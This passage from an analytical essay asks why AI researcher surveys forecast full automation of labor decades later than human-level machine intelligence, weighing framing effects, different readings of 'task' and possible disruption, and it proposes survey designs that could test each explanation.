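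The obvious objection is that machines might do every part of a job and still be unable to do the whole job. A hospital might have machines that beat a nurse at taking blood, recording symptoms and reassuring relatives, and still need someone to notice which of these matters most at the moment. Cost is a similar problem. Twenty specialized machines might each be cheaper than a person at one task, but coordinating them might cost more than employing one person to do all twenty. Both objections depend on a narrow meaning of "task". If deciding what to do next is a task, and so is doing the whole set together, HLMI already includes them and the argument holds. According to Jeffrey Heninger, who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace originally meant the word broadly enough for a whole occupation to count as one complicated task. The HLMI question doesn't include this explanation.

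Even if the implication holds, no respondent is known to have contradicted it, because nobody answered both questions. But if the groups were similar, some people must have considered HLMI more likely than FAOL. In the 2023 survey, the average probability of HLMI passed 50% in 2047, while in Adamczewski's rerun the average for FAOL was only 20% for 2051. If everyone had answered both questions and the averages had stayed the same, the average for 2051 would have been more than 30 percentage points higher for HLMI. One person's two answers can differ by at most 100 points, so more than 30% of respondents would have had to consider HLMI more likely. Those people would either have been inconsistent or have understood the questions in a way that makes such answers reasonable.

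### A framing effect on one question

If respondents had the same event in mind for both questions, as the survey's authors intended, the gap is a framing effect.

The best evidence that question framing explains the gap is that these forecasts also change a lot when the wording changes but the meaning clearly doesn't. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years away when respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 years away when they gave years for fixed probabilities. Asking for a probability instead of a year can therefore double the forecast time. Framing would need to have a larger effect to explain the gap, since FAOL dates have been roughly three to four times as far off as HLMI dates.

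Framing effects can be much larger than that. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of other unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace notes that she knows of only one observation of this effect. It also involves very small probabilities, which people find especially hard to judge, so it shows that examples can change estimates greatly but not that they did here.

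The FAOL questions use occupations as examples. Full automation requires every job to be automatable, so it has not arrived if even one job cannot be automated. Similarly, the date for HLMI can be no earlier than the date for the hardest task, but HLMI respondents were not asked to think of a hard task.

People may judge a possibility to be more likely when it is broken down into its parts, which psychologists call "unpacking" it. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When students instead gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the total was 73%. Similarly, survey respondents who had just considered surgeons, AI researchers and a hard job of their own choosing should think it more likely that some job still can't be automated,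 and so give a later date for FAOL.

*If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (Kruger and Evans, 2004) found a similar effect in time estimates. Participants estimated how long they would need for tasks such as holiday shopping, formatting a document and preparing food. Those who first listed the steps gave longer estimates, and the effect was greater for tasks with more parts.

Neither paper tested this survey or anything like a forecast of technology a century ahead. Their results are also mixed on which date to trust. In two of Kruger and Evans's experiments, listing the steps made estimates less biased, which would favor the FAOL date. But Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking raised the estimates for both natural and unnatural causes of death, the latter from 32% to 53%. Those estimates can't both have become more accurate, since every death is one or the other. Unpacking seems to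 raise estimates whether or not that makes them more accurate.

The 2016 medians fit this explanation fairly well. The median date for automating the job of AI researcher was only ten years later than the one for HLMI. Most of the gap appears at the next step, where respondents named a hard job and gave it a median of 100 years. This is only suggestive, because a harder job should get a later date on any explanation. Also, the first example was truck driver, with a median of 10 years, which might have led respondents to give earlier dates in the answers that followed.

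The split that Adamczewski found in the 2023 FAOL answers, with one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, is harder to explain this way. If the examples made everyone somewhat more cautious, they should have moved the whole distribution later instead of dividing it. The examples may have made some respondents much more cautious and had no effect on others, but we would also expect a split if respondents understood the FAOL question in two different ways.

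### Two different questions

If the two groups were forecasting different events, their answers may not conflict. The 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues, which is more specific about this than the later journal article, suggests that people may think of occupations but not tasks as including physical work, or may take FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines. Both ideas came from testing the questions, which Grace describes as having people explain aloud what they thought the questions meant while they took the survey. The preprint doesn't report how many people interpreted the questions in these ways.

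If respondents took "every task" to mean only mental tasks, HLMI would be easier to reach and they would expect it earlier. For this to explain the whole gap, they would have to expect robots to take at least another half century to catch up at physical work after machines had surpassed people at all mental work. Heninger notes that AI would be helping with robotics research during that time.

The answers about particular jobs don't suggest that physical work was the main obstacle. In 2016, AI researcher was the only named job with a later date than HLMI, and it is mostly desk work. In 2023, surgeon also had a later date, which gives this explanation slightly more support. But respondents to the 2023 survey thought that a machine would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, seven years before HLMI. The jobs that the FAOL group picked as among the last don't suggest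 that physical work was the main obstacle either. After computing and the sciences, the most common categories were healthcare, management, and the arts and media. Healthcare includes a lot of physical work, but construction and repair are not on the list.

**Adoption.** Respondents may have estimated when machines will have replaced human workers, despite the instruction to consider feasibility. This would make their FAOL dates later, since a few employers who preferred people could postpone full replacement indefinitely. The name "full automation of labor" makes this reading more likely, because it sounds like a description of the economy.

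However, respondents had already given dates at least as late for their hard-to-automate job before they saw that name, just after a second reminder about feasibility. So the name can't have added much. The same comparison counts against the idea that respondents were worried about occupations that don't exist yet, because the job they picked had to be an existing one.

Respondents could have been thinking about adoption from the start, but their dates for easier jobs make this doubtful. The median of 10 years for truck drivers would then mean that respondents in 2016 saw an even chance of machines replacing truck drivers everywhere by 2026. Heninger also points out that the resulting future would be odd, because for more than 50 years employers would keep hiring people for jobs that machines could do better and more cheaply.

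**Disruption.** The FAOL question's lack of a no-disruption assumption makes FAOL later if respondents expect a war or some other catastrophe to hold up research. We can estimate how likely they would have to think it. Suppose that both groups agree about what happens without a disruption, and that a disruption prevents full automation within the period. Then

P(FAOL) = P(HLMI without disruption) × P(no disruption)

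The 2016 medians for 20 years were 0.01% for FAOL and 10% for HLMI, which imply a 99.9% chance of disruption. The 2023 medians for the same period, 2% and 30%, still imply a chance of about 93%. Medians from different groups don't have to obey this equation, but these implied chances are far too high to be realistic. They are also hard to reconcile with the group's other answers. In 2016, the people who gave the 0.01% figure also gave a 75% chance that truck driving would be automatable within 20 years, again without being asked to assume anything about disruption.

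Heninger considers pandemics, nuclear war, a collapse caused by AI itself and a successful campaign to pause AI research as possible disruptions. He doubts that respondents thought any of these likely enough to account for the gap, or that most of them read the wording closely enough to take disruption into account. The missing assumption might explain a few years of the gap, but hardly decades.

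The phrase "could be built" can't explain the gap, because if this difference in wording had any effect, it should have made FAOL earlier than HLMI, not later.

Respondents may have taken a "task" to be something short and well specified. They would then have predicted an earlier date for HLMI, because this reading leaves out the parts of jobs that are hard to define, such as choosing goals, dealing with surprises and being responsible for the result.

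The 2023 answers contain some evidence for this. Respondents gave 19 years for a machine that could take a one-sentence research question, conduct a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. They expected the job of AI researcher to take longer to automate than any of the 39 sample tasks. So they seem to think that being an AI researcher involves much more than producing papers. Part of the difference may come from the standards, though. A sample task counted as feasible if a leading lab could build a system for it within a year, whatever the system cost to run, while an occupation counted only if machines could do it better and more cheaply than people.

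The HLMI dates also resemble forecasts for a hard but well-defined task. In 2016, the aggregate forecast was 45 years for HLMI and 43 for proving publishable theorems. In 2023, the aggregate forecast put HLMI after all but one of the sample tasks, but only a few years after several of the hardest. Respondents would have given roughly these answers if they had imagined the hardest tasks of this kind and estimated dates for those.

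This reading can explain a gap of any size, because there is no obvious limit to how long the ill-defined parts of a job might take to automate. That makes it harder to test. It also implies, implausibly, that respondents expected the rest of human work to take about another 70 years to automate, even with machines that beat people at every well-defined task doing a great deal of AI research. Some people may believe this, but it is a strong claim to attribute to a typical respondent on the basis of one word.

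### Heninger's assessment

Heninger reviewed the explanations in 2025 and found none of them completely satisfactory. He thinks several may have combined to produce the gap. His best guess is that it has to do with what people imagine a "task" to be.

He also suggests that they might have got that idea from the examples they saw first. On his account, the FAOL group saw four occupations before the main question, while the HLMI group saw four of the sample tasks. If each group took its examples as typical, the HLMI group would have pictured an easier milestone, because the tasks mostly had earlier forecast dates than the harder occupations.

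This explanation can't be right for the first two surveys, because respondents answered the HLMI question before they saw any sample tasks, and the gap appeared anyway. In the 2016 printout, AI Impacts labels the HLMI question "1 of 7" and the sample tasks "5 of 7", and its 2022 questionnaire has the same order.

The question order may have been different in 2023. AI Impacts mentions changes to "the order and flow of the questions" that year but doesn't explain them on its results page. Grace says that human extinction first came up on the third page of questions, and that half of the respondents had been asked about everyday risks from AI before then. The sample tasks could therefore have come before HLMI, but these statements don't establish that they did. If they did, the change made little difference, since the ratio between the two forecasts was about the same in 2022 and 2023.

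The other half of Heninger's suggestion is sound, since the FAOL group did see occupations first in every survey. His main guess also doesn't depend on the sample tasks. AI researchers spend much of their time on benchmarks, which are collections of narrow, well-specified tasks, so they might well think of tasks this way even without seeing examples.

That leaves the narrow meaning of "task" and the effect of thinking about hard jobs as the most promising explanations. They are difficult to tell apart because, under both, the HLMI group failed to consider the most difficult parts of human work. If someone pointed this out, respondents who had been influenced by the framing would agree that their forecast should have covered an AI researcher's whole job and would probably move it later, while respondents who had a narrower event in mind would stand by their date.

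### Tests that would separate the explanations

The optional comments respondents left on how they interpreted the questions may contain some relevant evidence. The journal articles on the surveys don't discuss them, and reading the comments would take much less work than running another survey.

The most direct test, which Heninger also proposes, is to ask the same people both questions. This would add little to the survey, because respondents in the FAOL group already read the definition of HLMI later, when they are asked about its effects on humanity. The order should be random, since people may adjust their second answer to fit the first. Researchers could then ask anyone who still gives a later date for FAOL whether machines might be able to do every task but not every job. A "yes" would mean the respondent sees HLMI and FAOL as different events, while a respondent who wants to change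 one of the dates was probably influenced by the framing.

Another test is to swap the lead-ins. At present, the question and the lead-in always change together, so two of the four possible combinations are missing:

| | No occupations first | Occupations first |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2047 (2023 survey) | Not tried |
| FAOL | Not tried | 2116 (2023 survey) |

If the gap is caused by asking about occupations before the FAOL question, people who get the FAOL question on its own should give dates close to 2047, and people who get the HLMI question after the occupations should give dates close to 2116. If it is caused by the meaning of "task" and "occupation", FAOL dates should stay close to 2116 and HLMI dates close to 2047, with or without the occupations first. An intermediate result would show roughly how much each contributes. The 2023 survey was big enough for this test, since half of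 its FAOL group would have been almost twice as large as the whole FAOL group in 2022.

Both groups should also get the same assumption about disruption. To measure its effect, the researchers could include it for a random half of each group. The calculation above suggests that the effect would be small, but if including the assumption moved FAOL dates decades earlier, disruption would explain much more of the gap than estimated here.

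Heninger's idea about the sample tasks may be testable with existing survey data. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen tasks, so some saw harder tasks than others. If the tasks came first in 2023, and if they shaped what people understood by "every task", people who saw harder tasks should have given later dates for HLMI. The comparison should rank the tasks' difficulty by their average forecast across all respondents rather than each respondent's own forecasts, because someone who is optimistic about AI in general will give early dates for both the tasks and HLMI. The 2016 and 2022 surveys can serve as a check, because their respondents saw the tasks only after answering the HLMI question, so any relationship between the difficulty of their tasks and their HLMI dates would have to be due to chance.
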